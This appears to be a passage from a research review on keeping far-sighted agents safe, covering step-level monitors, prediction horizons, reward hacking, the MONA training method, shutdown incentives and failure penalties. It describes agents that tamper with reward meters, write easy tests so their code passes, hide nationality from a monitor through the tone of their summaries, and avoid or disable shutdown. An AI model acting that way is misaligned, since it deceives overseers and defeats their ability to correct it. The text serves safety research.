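The argument fails for tasks in which the agent can always take a harmless action, such as stopping. If every state outside the failure set has at least one action that keeps the agent outside it, the agent can avoid failure forever. None of these states is then irrecoverable, and a one-step check is enough as long as it recognises failures correctly.

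Many tasks for language-model agents come close to this. An agent about to email private records to a stranger can simply not send them. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor for such agents that reads each proposed action and decides whether to allow it, ask for clarification or stop the agent. For each recorded run that ended in harm, they marked the step where the risk first became visible, the step that broke the rules and the last step where stopping would still have prevented the harm.

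Stopping an agent earlier than necessary can block legitimate work. In one of their examples, an agent has to read personal data to write an authorised report, so a monitor that raised the alarm when the agent read the data would prevent the report from being written. Their training data include 512 pairs of runs, one harmful and one harmless, that are identical until the step that breaks the rules. Any alarm before that step in the harmful run would also stop the harmless one.

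Gu and colleagues tested the larger version of their monitor on 1,260 harmful runs. It first intervened at the last preventable step in 29.3 per cent of them, earlier in 59.8 per cent, and missed the other 10.9 per cent. Two other monitors missed fewer harmful runs, but they flagged 59 and 65 per cent of the safe runs.

These monitors assess only the next step, but they need a record of many earlier steps to do so. Two general content filters, which judge whether a piece of text is harmful, failed to stop 47 and 76 per cent of the harmful runs in time, because the violations often looked harmless on their own. These results come from recorded runs, in which an AI model marked the last step where the harm could still be prevented. Nobody stopped a live agent at that step to confirm that doing so would have avoided the harm.

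Stopping can also cause harm. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave both copies unusable. Pandya and colleagues point out that an agent can cause a crash by refusing to steer a fast car towards safety.

Even an accurate one-step check may not prevent every violation in digital tasks. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the agent's environment and checked the result against the safety rules before allowing the real action. For an agent based on Qwen3.5-27B, this raised the average safety score from 76.8 to 84.7 out of 100, but violations still occurred later in the runs. The score doesn't show how many of these violations had become unavoidable and how many the checks failed to recognise.

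### A guardrail trained on outcomes

Pandya and colleagues tested the argument for looking ahead in a task where the agent can't stop. They built a guardrail called ReGuard from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters. ReGuard's monitor estimates whether a proposed action will lead to failure later, and if so, its fallback policy supplies a safer one. Both rely on a safety value function, which estimates how close the agent will come to failure if it does its best to avoid it. ReGuard learned this function by reinforcement learning in a simulator, from what happened after each action. Because ReGuard checks only an agent's proposed actions, the same guardrail can protect different language models without access to their internals.

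In the main experiment, a simulated car moves at a constant 10 m/s. Every half second, or every 5 metres, the driving agent reads a text description of the car's surroundings and chooses to steer left, right or straight on. The car has to reach the end of the track without leaving it or hitting either of two round obstacles. Its tightest turn has a radius of 12 metres. If it is heading straight for the centre of an obstacle with a radius of 10 metres, it has to start turning at least 8.4 metres from the obstacle's edge to avoid a crash. At 8 metres, every choice is still safe for the next step, but the car can no longer avoid the obstacle.

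Pandya and colleagues first let each guardrail drive the car by itself. They compared ReGuard with a far-sighted "privileged" policy, which had access to the car's exact position and heading, and with two one-step versions. The one-step versions learned from a reward for each individual choice, not from what happened later in the run.

| Driver | What it learned from | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
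| Privileged policy | Later outcomes, with exact position and heading | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| One-step, privileged | Whether each choice matched the privileged policy's | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | Later outcomes, with text descriptions | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| One-step, realistic | A language model's verdict on each choice | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal thinking | No training for this task | 39.5% | 59.4% |

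A few runs ended in neither success nor failure. ReGuard failed about a third as often as the realistic one-step version. This supports training on later outcomes, but the one-step version with privileged training did better than ReGuard.

A one-step signal works if whatever produces it has already looked ahead. The privileged policy had learned which choices lead to crashes several steps later, so its preferred action at each step took the future into account, much as a Q-value does. A driver that learns to match those choices one at a time benefits from that foresight without having to predict anything itself. Approval from a far-sighted overseer could work the same way.

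The realistic one-step version had no such help. Its reward came from a language model that judged, often badly, whether each choice would keep the car safe in the future and let it reach the goal. The gap between 77.3 and 44.4 per cent therefore reflects the model's poor judgement as well as the one-step form of the reward. The untrained models in the experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and a stronger model might judge much better.

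Pandya and colleagues then had three ordinary language models drive and used the guardrails only to intervene. For comparison, they retrained an existing safety classifier, LlamaGuard, to predict whether the next action would cause an immediate failure. When LlamaGuard raised an alarm, the one-step driver with privileged training took over the steering. This driver had succeeded in 81.9 per cent of runs by itself, but as a fallback it did little to improve the language models' success rate.

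The one-step driver could turn well before an obstacle when it controlled the whole run, but as a fallback it took over only when an alarm was raised one step from a crash, which was usually too late to steer clear. ReGuard learned its monitor and fallback policy together, so its alarms came while the fallback could still help. It had the highest success rate with all three language models. LlamaGuard without a fallback had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it raised an alarm.

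ReGuard's monitor still identified as unsafe only 56 per cent of the proposed actions that ReGuard's own fallback policy could not recover from. The monitor was nearly always right about whether the privileged policy could stay safe from a given state, but ReGuard's fallback drove less well than the privileged policy. As a result, ReGuard let the car into situations that only a better driver could have handled. The beginner on narrow roads made the opposite mistake, judging the roads by a poor driver's ability.

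The shopping experiment, which used only eight carts, adds little. ReGuard met the budget with seven carts, compared with five for the untrained model it was built from. GPT-4o also did so with seven, without special training. In the example that Pandya and colleagues show, it removed the most expensive items first, which is the greedy strategy that solves the task without foresight.

In a third experiment, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to another language model that played a human driver. When ReGuard intervened only as needed, the driver's success rate rose from 44.9 to 64.2 per cent. With a stubborn driver, who did the opposite of any advice that didn't sound urgent, the rate rose from 26.4 to 41.6 per cent. But ReGuard had already received the steering direction from the privileged policy, so the experiment mainly tested whether ReGuard could persuade the driver.

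Training on outcomes also requires a simulator that reliably shows what each action leads to. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks for AI agents have no such simulator. ReGuard can learn only one fixed definition of failure at a time, and it has no formal guarantee of safety.

### How far ahead is far enough

If predictions were perfect, an agent could stay safe by looking one step further than the warning horizon H*. In practice, predictions usually get worse with distance. Suppose a model's prediction of the next state is off by an amount ε, and the system multiplies any existing error by a factor L at each step. If the errors all point the same way, the total after n steps is

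ε · (Lⁿ − 1) / (L − 1)

With L = 1.1, the error is about 16ε after 10 steps, 98ε after 25 and 1,164ε after 50. This growth is called compounding prediction error, and it is worst in unstable systems, such as a robot losing its balance, where small differences grow quickly. If L is below 1, the total error never exceeds ε/(1 − L), and long predictions remain useful. When the error is large, a safety check that allows for it may reject almost every action, but a check that ignores it may approve an action that leads to disaster.

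Ju and colleagues trained a network, called a safety critic, to estimate directly whether a simulated four-legged robot would avoid failure for the next H steps, instead of predicting the future one step at a time. When an action would reduce this estimate too much, a safety filter adjusts the action slightly. After the robot learned on flat ground, they tested it on flat and uneven ground, with either random errors in its movements or sudden shoves stronger than those in training.

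They compared horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps. All four made the robot more robust than it was without a filter. With a horizon of 1 it tended to fail more often under strong disturbances. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, gave the most consistent results, with success rates at or near the best in most tests. At 50 steps the filter often became too cautious, which lowered the robot's return and sometimes its success rate too. (An appendix lists the horizon as 5, which conflicts with the rest of the paper.)

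Ju and colleagues explain that a longer horizon makes the critic harder to train and its training data noisier. During training, they label a state unsafe if the robot fails within the next H steps, but the failure may result from a later shove or mistake that has nothing to do with that state. For example, if there is a 1 per cent chance at each step that a shove knocks over even a perfectly balanced robot, a good state has a 1 per cent chance of being labelled unsafe with a horizon of 1, 22 per cent with a horizon of 25 and 39 per cent with a horizon of 50. Ju and colleagues reduce the problem by giving distant failures less weight. A failure 25 steps away counts for 28 per cent as much as an immediate one, and a failure 50 steps away for 8 per cent. They also report that critics with longer horizons are more likely to overfit, meaning that they learn peculiarities of the training conditions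 and do worse when conditions change.

The best horizon for this robot is therefore the one that balances earlier warnings against less reliable ones.

Language-model agents face a similar trade-off over much less regular tasks. *SafePred* (2026) describes a guardrail for agents that operate computers. It uses a language model to predict the consequences of each action, and the paper reports that it recognises long-term risks better than guardrails that only react. Zhao and colleagues tested this kind of prediction by giving seven models recorded runs and asking whether the next action, or one up to five actions later, would break a safety rule. Several models missed many more risky actions when they were further away. Their overall accuracy often stayed high because most actions were harmless. If 5 per cent of actions are risky, a model that never gives a warning is right 95 per cent of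 the time.

Zhao and colleagues also tested four models as agents. When a guardrail blocked actions that it predicted would be unsafe, all four agents' scores for following the rules in digital office tasks rose, by between 2.7 and 10.1 points out of 100. This took about 6.3 times as many tokens. In simulated household tasks, the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose from 20 to 33 per cent for one agent and fell for the other three.

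The gains in the office tasks are also weaker evidence of foresight than they appear. When Zhao and colleagues reversed the guardrail's predictions for one agent, swapping "safe" and "dangerous", the agent's safety score rose from 85.1 to 90.1. But its task completion score fell from 82.4 to 13.7, so it had mostly avoided breaking rules by getting very little done.

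## When looking further ahead makes an agent less safe

Looking further ahead can help less than expected when an agent's predictions are poor. Even with perfect predictions, it can make the agent more dangerous if the reward differs from what the designers want. An agent that plans over many steps can exploit that difference in ways that a myopic agent would have no reason to try.

Suppose the pump's reward comes from a flow meter. While the pump is intact, the controller can spend one step tampering with the meter. It earns nothing on that step, but the meter then reports a flow of 3 at every later step, whatever the pump does. With γ = 0.99, tampering has a return of 297, compared with 100 for running slowly and 19.1 for running fast. A controller with γ = 0 never tampers, because tampering earns nothing at the next step, but it runs the pump fast and breaks it. Running slowly beats tampering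 only if γ is below 1/3 and beats running fast only if γ is above 0.933, so no discount factor makes the controller run the pump slowly, as its designers want.

The most serious objection to far-sighted agents is that the overseer, the person or program that evaluates the agent, may be unable to tell that anything is wrong because the reward looks excellent.

### Single-step and multi-step reward hacking

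Reward hacking means earning high reward through behaviour the designers did not want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot flatters a user who then rates the answer highly. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy that earns a high return, and at least two of its steps are each necessary for that return but not sufficient alone. Tampering with the flow meter is multi-step because the tampering itself earns nothing, and the later steps earn 3 only because of it.

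Multi-step hacks are usually harder to detect. An agent that chooses from ten actions at each step has ten billion possible ten-step sequences. Early actions can also weaken the checks on later ones, or lead to situations that no person understands well enough to judge. Undetected hacks are likely to persist, because developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing bad behaviour and changing the reward.

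Coding agents already hack more severely on larger tasks. *SpecBench* (2026) measures reward hacking as a percentage-point gap that validation scores alone do not reveal. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks needing fewer than 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on tasks needing more than 25,000. But these figures relate hacking to task size, not to how far ahead the agents were trained to look. More capable models also had smaller gaps.

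### Foresight from the overseer

Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). An ordinary agent learns to choose the action with the highest Q-value:

r(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

A MONA agent learns to maximise

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where A(s, a), the approval, is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this forecast without observing what the action actually leads to, and training never adjusts an action because of rewards that arrive at later steps.

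The following table uses γ = 0.99. The overseer knows that running the pump fast breaks it, but doesn't know what tampering does. The overseer expects tampering to waste one step, after which the pump will run slowly as usual.

| Action | Reward now | Ordinary return | Overseer's forecast | Reward now plus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run slowly | 1 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Run fast | 2 | 19.1 | 17.1 | 19.1 |
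| Tamper with the meter | 0 | 297 | 99 | 99 |

The ordinary agent tampers. The MONA agent runs the pump slowly because the overseer sees no benefit in tampering, even though the overseer doesn't realise that tampering is harmful. The margin is narrow, because the MONA agent would also tamper if the overseer mistook the tampering for maintenance and raised the forecast by more than 1.

An agent has an incentive to control something if it could score higher by controlling it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that when an ordinary agent chooses an action, it has this incentive for every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has it only for the action's immediate result, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. A MONA agent therefore gains nothing by preparing a hack for a later step, but it can still gain by making its present action look better to the overseer than it is.

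The theorem does not rule out multi-step hacks by a MONA agent. The agent might take the first step of a hack by accident, because that step also looks good by itself, or it might have picked up an unwanted goal from other training. Farquhar and colleagues also couldn't prove a simple rule linking longer horizons to higher reward. In one small example they give, an agent earns 91 when it looks one step ahead and −91 when it looks two steps ahead.

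### Tests with code, loans and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks. Both agents received the same feedback in each task, and the methods differed only in whether later rewards could influence earlier actions.

In the coding task, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash learned from 649 short programming problems. For each problem, it first wrote ten tests that a correct program should pass. An unmodified copy of the model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The agent then wrote a program and earned reward for the share of its own tests the program passed. The ordinary agent learned to write tests that were too easy to expose a wrong program. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agent earned less measured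 reward but wrote better programs. Gemini could already solve such problems, so the experimenters told it in the prompt to be a bad programmer, which left room for improvement but made the task less realistic.

In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) asked Lindner, one of MONA's developers, why the MONA agent didn't write easy tests anyway, since they would be just as correct as thorough ones. Lindner replied that the model scoring the tests probably scored thorough ones higher, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. He also argued that without any reward for easy tests, nothing in training would push the agent towards them. The result may therefore depend partly on the overseer using better judgement than its instructions required.

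The loan task tested whether an agent would hide information from a monitor. Farquhar and colleagues generated loan applications in which the applicant's cash flow predicted the rewarded decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. The agent summarised each application, and a monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The agent then accepted or rejected the application from its summary alone, earning 1 for the rewarded decision or −1 for the other. An agent that ignores nationality can earn an average of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

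The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher, yet the monitor hardly ever penalised either. When the researchers changed only the applicants' nationality, the ordinary agent's reward fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed about the same. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. The penalty does not explain why it did so indirectly, because it still did this in an experiment where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

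The camera task takes place on a 4 × 4 grid, where the agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. Each box pushed in adds 1 to the reward, each step subtracts 0.01, and the episode ends when a camera records a box going in. If the agent interferes with the camera first, it can collect the reward for both boxes. With accurate approval, an agent that optimised one step ahead did the task as intended, while agents with long horizons learned to interfere with the camera. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, they could find a horizon at which it performed well without hacking.

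They also trained neural networks on this task. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) calculated from their published data that the ordinary agent hacked in 91.5 per cent of episodes, while the MONA agent hacked in none and did the task as intended in 99.9 per cent.

The researchers computed the policy that supplied approval in the camera task using the true objective, so the approval already reflected the right way to do the task. The myopic agent's foresight therefore came from a source that real designers may not have, as with the one-step guardrail that used privileged labels. The coding and loan tasks are better evidence because their overseers were imperfect, but each has only two steps.

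### What MONA gives up

A MONA agent won't learn good strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which looked like a blunder to top players at first but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult or impossible for a MONA agent to learn.

A MONA agent can still surpass its overseer, because people can often recognise a good idea that they would not have had themselves. Lindner, for example, finds research proposals much easier to judge than to write. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the value function of an expert's policy, the MONA agent earns at least as much expected return as the expert. Filan suggested measuring the loss in performance by training a Go program with approval based on a good amateur's judgement and seeing how far it surpassed the amateur.

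MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. In the coding task, an agent could still write a program that handles only the cases in its own tests. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are easier to detect, provided that each step is small enough for the overseer to evaluate. For example, an overseer might judge a research agent's approach after an hour instead of waiting to judge a full day's work.

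Lindner recommends making steps as long as possible without giving the agent time to cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan from which people can't recover. Designers therefore have to know how quickly the agent could reach an irrecoverable state. For the pump, even one step is too long if the overseer misjudges the action, because a single fast step makes the breakdown inevitable.

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for most AI systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacking in those systems before it did catastrophic harm, so MONA's loss of performance was not worth accepting. They made an exception for cases where even rare, well-disguised failures would be intolerable. Ordinary training against an imperfect monitor can teach an agent to evade the monitor.

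### When the agent can game the forecast

An agent can also earn approval by misleading the overseer who forecasts where its actions will lead. Filan describes an objection that Richard Ngo raised in 2020, in which an AI writes a book one paragraph at a time. The overseer approves the first paragraph because they expect the finished book to sell well, without realising that it will sell because it manipulates its readers. The AI receives no later reward during training, but the overseer's approval has already rewarded it for starting the plan.

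The most dangerous overseer is one who foresees the high reward but not how the agent will get it. A less perceptive overseer would have no reason to approve the first step, and a more perceptive one would reject it. In the pump example, an overseer who correctly predicted the meter's readings, but thought they showed real flow, would forecast 297 for tampering, and the hack would return. Lindner considers this combination unlikely in a person thinking through a plan, but more likely in a prediction market, where traders bet on an outcome. Some traders might foresee a high reward without telling anyone that it depends on a hack.

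Farquhar and colleagues produced a similar failure in the loan task. They had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision from each summary, and used the reward for that decision as the approval. The agent learned to influence the frozen copy through the tone of the summary, and nationality again affected the decisions. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its results. Of the methods they rank, the safest has the overseer forecast how they would finish the task themselves, and the least safe uses the real outcome, which turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

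*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) recommends almost the opposite. It studies chatbots that advise shoppers. Customers usually rate these conversations before they know whether the product is any good, so the rating depends on their expectations, which the chatbot can inflate. In Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), a language model simulates the customer's decision and its consequences, and the evaluator gives a rating only after seeing them. The chatbot can still influence what the simulated customer buys, but its false claims don't improve the simulated product.

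To test this, Liang and colleagues trained two versions of a chatbot, one on another language model's immediate ratings and the other on its hindsight ratings. They then had 200 people use one version or the other in ten shopping scenarios.

| Result with human shoppers | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
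| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that did not meet the stated requirement. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Shoppers were about equally happy with both chatbots at first, and the difference between the chatbots became clear only from the outcome.

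The results conflict less than the recommendations do. In the shop, the consequences were easy to judge and showed what the customer cared about, while the customer's forecast was unreliable. In the loan task, the outcome score was flawed because it rewarded decisions based on nationality. Showing the overseer the consequences helps if the overseer can judge them correctly, but otherwise it gives the agent a reason to produce consequences that merely look good. Liang and colleagues also caution that a simple simulation may miss important effects in longer, more complicated tasks.

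In practice, MONA would need approval from an imperfect source, and Heath made a first attempt to build one. He trained simple classifiers to estimate whether an action in the camera task would lead to the intended behaviour or to a hack, and used the difference between the estimates as the reward. The best agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9 per cent of episodes. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. The result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that usually fails at the task has few opportunities to hack.

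### Shutdown as a permanent loss

Foresight creates another problem even if nobody can tamper with the reward. An agent that maximises return can treat being switched off the same way as breaking the pump, because both end its reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives a short proof of this.

The 2025 proof gives switching off a value of 0, so an optimal agent refuses to switch off whenever continuing has a positive value. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) gives the example of an agent that avoids ending a game because it can earn nothing afterwards. The incentive depends on the sign of the rewards. If every step before shutdown has a negative reward, the best policy is to shut down at once, which is fairly safe but makes the agent useless.

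The discount factor affects how strong the incentive is. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) considers an agent that people shut down with probability p at each step, which changes its effective discount factor from γ to γ(1 − p). If p is 1 per cent and γ is 0.99, running the pump slowly is worth about 50 instead of 100. Suppose the controller can disable the off switch by giving up one step's reward. Disabling it returns 99, so the controller does it. At γ = 0.9, disabling the switch would return 9, slightly less than the 9.2 from running slowly and leaving the switch alone. Disabling the switch has the higher return once γ exceeds about 0.91. Any controller that looks far enough ahead to preserve this pump would therefore also disable the switch.

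There is more dispute about whether advanced AI systems in general would resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a theorem by Elliott Thornley about an agent that can make someone more or less likely to press a shutdown button. Under six assumptions, the agent reliably tries to prevent the press if it prefers what happens when the button isn't pressed, and reliably tries to cause the press if it prefers what happens when it is. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, apart from the effects of doing so.

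Thorstad objects that a request to shut down is also evidence that continuing may be disastrous, so an agent that cares about human wishes may prefer to comply. This is a good objection to treating resistance as inevitable. But it doesn't suggest that the pump's controller would comply, because the controller's reward includes neither human wishes nor the harm that the request might be meant to prevent.

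Thorstad also discusses a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár for agents with γ close to 1. For any reward function that favours shutdown in an unfamiliar situation, exchanging the rewards of two states can produce another that favours continuing. If training were equally likely to produce every reward function that fits the training data, shutdown could become very unlikely. Thorstad rejects that assumption because trained models generalise from similar cases, so a model that has learned to comply with some shutdown requests will probably comply with others.

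Experiments with language models don't settle the matter. Thorstad describes a 2026 study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, then warned them that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Telling them to allow shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When another team told three leading models how to comply, or why the shutdown was happening, the models stopped resisting. The original instructions asked the models to finish the problems, so they may have been trying to complete the task rather than to preserve future reward.

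One proposed remedy is to train agents to have no preference about how long they run. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained such agents in grid worlds where they collect coins. Thorstad illustrates the drawback with an agent that can run for two steps or press a button to run for five. An ordinary agent presses the button if the extra time lets it collect more coins. The neutral agent chooses each length half the time, no matter how many coins it gives up. This removes one reason to resist shutdown, but it also makes the agent indifferent to gaining time for useful work.

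### Whose foresight

MONA removes the agent's own incentive to disable the switch for the sake of later reward. Any remaining incentive depends on the overseer's judgement. The agent has no reason to disable the switch if the overseer disapproves, but the incentive returns if the overseer counts the extra running time as a benefit when forecasting.

Ordinary training and MONA therefore differ in who looks ahead. Ordinary training optimises the agent to find anything that will raise later reward, including plans nobody else has thought of. With MONA, the overseer decides which future benefits count, so the agent can still act for the long term, but only in ways the overseer's forecasts favour.

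MONA still requires foresight, but from the overseer, who has to see past the warning horizon. If the flow meter works and can't be tampered with, an ordinary controller with γ = 0.99 keeps the pump intact. A MONA controller whose overseer looks only five steps ahead breaks it, because running fast looks twice as good over those five steps. Ordinary training is safer for harms that the reward measures correctly but the overseer can't foresee, and MONA is safer for harms that the overseer would reject but the reward doesn't measure.

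## How large a penalty must be

Designers can make the reward reflect a harm by adding a penalty for reaching the failure set. They usually choose the penalty's size by rule of thumb, then raise it if the trained agent still fails. Thomas and colleagues instead calculate how large the penalty must be, which depends heavily on how long the failure takes to occur.

### The penalty lemma

Suppose transitions are deterministic and every reward outside the failure set lies between r_min and r_max. An agent that enters the failure set stays there forever and receives a penalty C at every step. An irrecoverable state leads to failure within H* steps. An action is unsafe if it leads to failure or an irrecoverable state, and safe otherwise.

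After an unsafe action, the best the agent can hope for is the maximum reward for H* steps, followed by the cost for ever:

r_max · (1 + γ + … + γ^(H*−1)) − C · (γ^H* + γ^(H*+1) + …) = [ r_max · (1 − γ^H*) − C · γ^H* ] / (1 − γ)

After a safe action, some policy avoids failure for ever. Even if that policy earns only the minimum reward at every step, its return is

r_min / (1 − γ)

Every safe action therefore beats every unsafe one if the first expression is smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ gives

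r_max · (1 − γ^H*) − C · γ^H* < r_min

Moving the terms with γ^H* to the right gives

r_max − r_min < (r_max + C) · γ^H*

and solving for C gives the lemma:

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H* − r_max

With such a C, the optimal policy never leaves the safe set. The condition is often stricter than necessary, because it compares the best possible unsafe future with the worst possible safe one.

The exponent in the lemma is one too small. H* counts from the irrecoverable state, but the agent also collects a reward on the step that takes it there, so the failure can come H* + 1 steps after the decision. If the pump breaks after k = 100 fast steps, H* is 99, and C = 0.71 satisfies the lemma as printed. But running fast then has a return of 100.8, which is still higher than the return of 100 for running slowly. Replacing H* with H* + 1 fixes the proof.

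### Penalties for distant failures

For the pump, r_max is 2, r_min is 1 and the corrected exponent is k, the number of fast steps before the breakdown. The controller runs the pump slowly if

C > 1/γᵏ − 2

Here the condition is exact, because running fast earns the maximum reward until the breakdown and running slowly earns the minimum. With γ = 0.99, running slowly has a discounted return of 100 regardless of the delay.

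| Delay k (steps) | Value of fast without a penalty | Choice without a penalty | C must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.1 | slow | −0.89 |
| 69 | 100.03 | fast | 0.0007 |
| 100 | 126.8 | fast | 0.73 |
| 500 | 198.7 | fast | 150 |
| 1,000 | 200.0 | fast | 23,160 |

A negative threshold means the controller needs no penalty. With a delay of 10 steps, it would keep the pump intact even if a broken pump gave a reward of 0.89 per step. But when the breakdown is 69 or more steps away, a controller with no penalty chooses actions that are certain to break the pump, even though its perfect model predicts the breakdown.

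The required penalty C grows exponentially with the delay because discounting shrinks the penalty's weight exponentially. At γ = 0.99, the weight halves about every 69 steps, so the required C roughly doubles with each further 69 steps of delay. This threshold depends on the delay relative to the agent's effective horizon. For a delay of 100 steps, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 raises the threshold from 0.73 to more than 37,000. For a delay of 1,000 steps, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers it from 23,160 to 0.72.

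A designer who does not know the delay therefore cannot be certain that a penalty is large enough. The same is true if the delay is random. Suppose that each fast step has a probability q of breaking the pump. Constant fast running will eventually break it, but with γ = 0.99 the controller avoids fast running only if C exceeds 1/(99q) − 1. This threshold is 9.1 for q = 0.001 and 10,100 for q = 0.000001. The first value is far below the 23,160 required for a fixed delay of 1,000 steps, even though the average delay is the same, because some breakdowns come early, when discounting barely reduces the penalty. For any C, however, the controller will still run fast if q is small enough.

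*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that in some environments, a discounted reward chosen without knowing the transition probabilities cannot guarantee that the optimal policy will satisfy a safety goal as reliably as possible. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) instead translates such goals into average rewards per step, so the delay before a catastrophe doesn't matter.

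### Penalising the earlier state

A penalty of C at every step forever is equivalent to a single penalty of C/(1 − γ) on arrival in the failure set. For the pump, with γ = 0.99 and a delay of 1,000 steps, that single penalty must be about 2.3 million. If the designer instead applies the penalty when the pump enters the first countdown state, about 101 is enough.

*Safe Value Functions* concludes that whenever one unsafe state leads to another, designers should penalise the earlier one. But they rarely have a list of the irrecoverable states.

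The same work proves that a finite penalty is always enough in a deterministic system if failure, once unavoidable, happens within a fixed number of steps. Any larger penalty leads to the same optimal behaviour, because a policy that never fails never incurs it. For example, running the pump slowly is worth 100 whether the penalty C is 1 or a billion.

The penalty needed also depends on the ordinary reward. In one example with γ = 0.6, a simulated satellite has to avoid crashing or drifting out of radio range. If it earns 1 for resting at a target position and 0 otherwise, any penalty above zero is enough. If it earns 1 for being near that position at any speed, the penalty has to be 111, because the satellite can collect reward while moving too fast to avoid failure. A third reward, which subtracts 1 for high speed and a little for using the thruster, requires a penalty of 136, because it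 makes some safe states look worse than doomed ones.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (Zhang and Guo, 2022) tries to apply the penalty earlier without knowing which states are irrecoverable. It trains a classifier on runs that ended in failure, uses it to estimate the risk of each action, and subtracts λ times that risk from the reward. The paper derives how large λ must be by assuming that the estimated risk rises linearly over a failing run. For a run that fails after 1,000 steps, with γ = 0.99, rewards between 1 and 2, an initial risk of zero and an alarm threshold of 10 per cent, the formula gives a λ of about 27. If the estimated risk instead stays near zero until shortly before the failure, discounting shrinks this penalty too, and λ would have to be larger.

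### When safe actions also carry risk

In a deterministic system, an agent that takes a safe action can avoid failure afterward, and so avoid the penalty. When outcomes depend on chance, even the safest action may end in failure. A higher penalty then lowers the value of every action, including the one the designers want.

Thomas and colleagues outline a version of the lemma for this case. It compares a p-safe action, after which the risk of ever failing can stay below p, with a dangerous one, which leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q. If the penalty is large enough to make the return from a failing run negative, the two bounds, multiplied by 1 − γ, are

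Dangerous action, at most: r_max · (1 − qγᴴ) − qγᴴ · C

p-safe action, at least: (1 − p) · r_min − p · C

Each extra unit of C lowers the first bound by qγᴴ and the second by p. Raising C therefore helps only if qγᴴ is greater than p, and then the condition is

C > [ r_max · (1 − qγᴴ) − (1 − p) · r_min ] / (qγᴴ − p)

A second, similar inequality covers failing runs whose return is still positive. If qγᴴ is at most p, the proof does not give a sufficient penalty. With p = 0.01, q = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, the proof works only when the delay H is at most 447 steps.

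Thomas and colleagues also remark that q can't exceed p, but this is true only if some action's risk is at or very near p. If it were always true, their condition could never hold when p is above zero, because discounting makes qγᴴ smaller than q. If every action is either much safer or much more dangerous than p, q can be far above p, as in the example, and the proof works for short delays.

When the condition fails, a suitable penalty may still exist, since the bounds describe extreme cases, but sometimes none does. Suppose the pump has a fault that will certainly break it in 500 steps. A repair would remove the fault but has a 1 per cent chance of breaking the pump at the next step. With γ = 0.99, the certain breakdown has a discounted weight of 0.0066, and the risky repair 0.0099. The controller therefore leaves the fault alone, and raising C increases the advantage of doing so.

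*The Oversight Game* (2025) finds a sufficient penalty under a stronger assumption. It models an agent and a human who can each choose extra oversight at a cost. It assumes that a completely safe joint policy exists and that every unsafe one breaks the rules with probability at least η. Any penalty is then large enough if it exceeds the highest oversight cost per step divided by (1 − γ)η. If that cost is 1 and γ is 0.99, the threshold is 10,000 for η = 0.01 and a million for η = 0.0001. Without a minimum probability, a policy could break the rules so rarely that the expected penalty would be negligible.

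### Planning with a learned model

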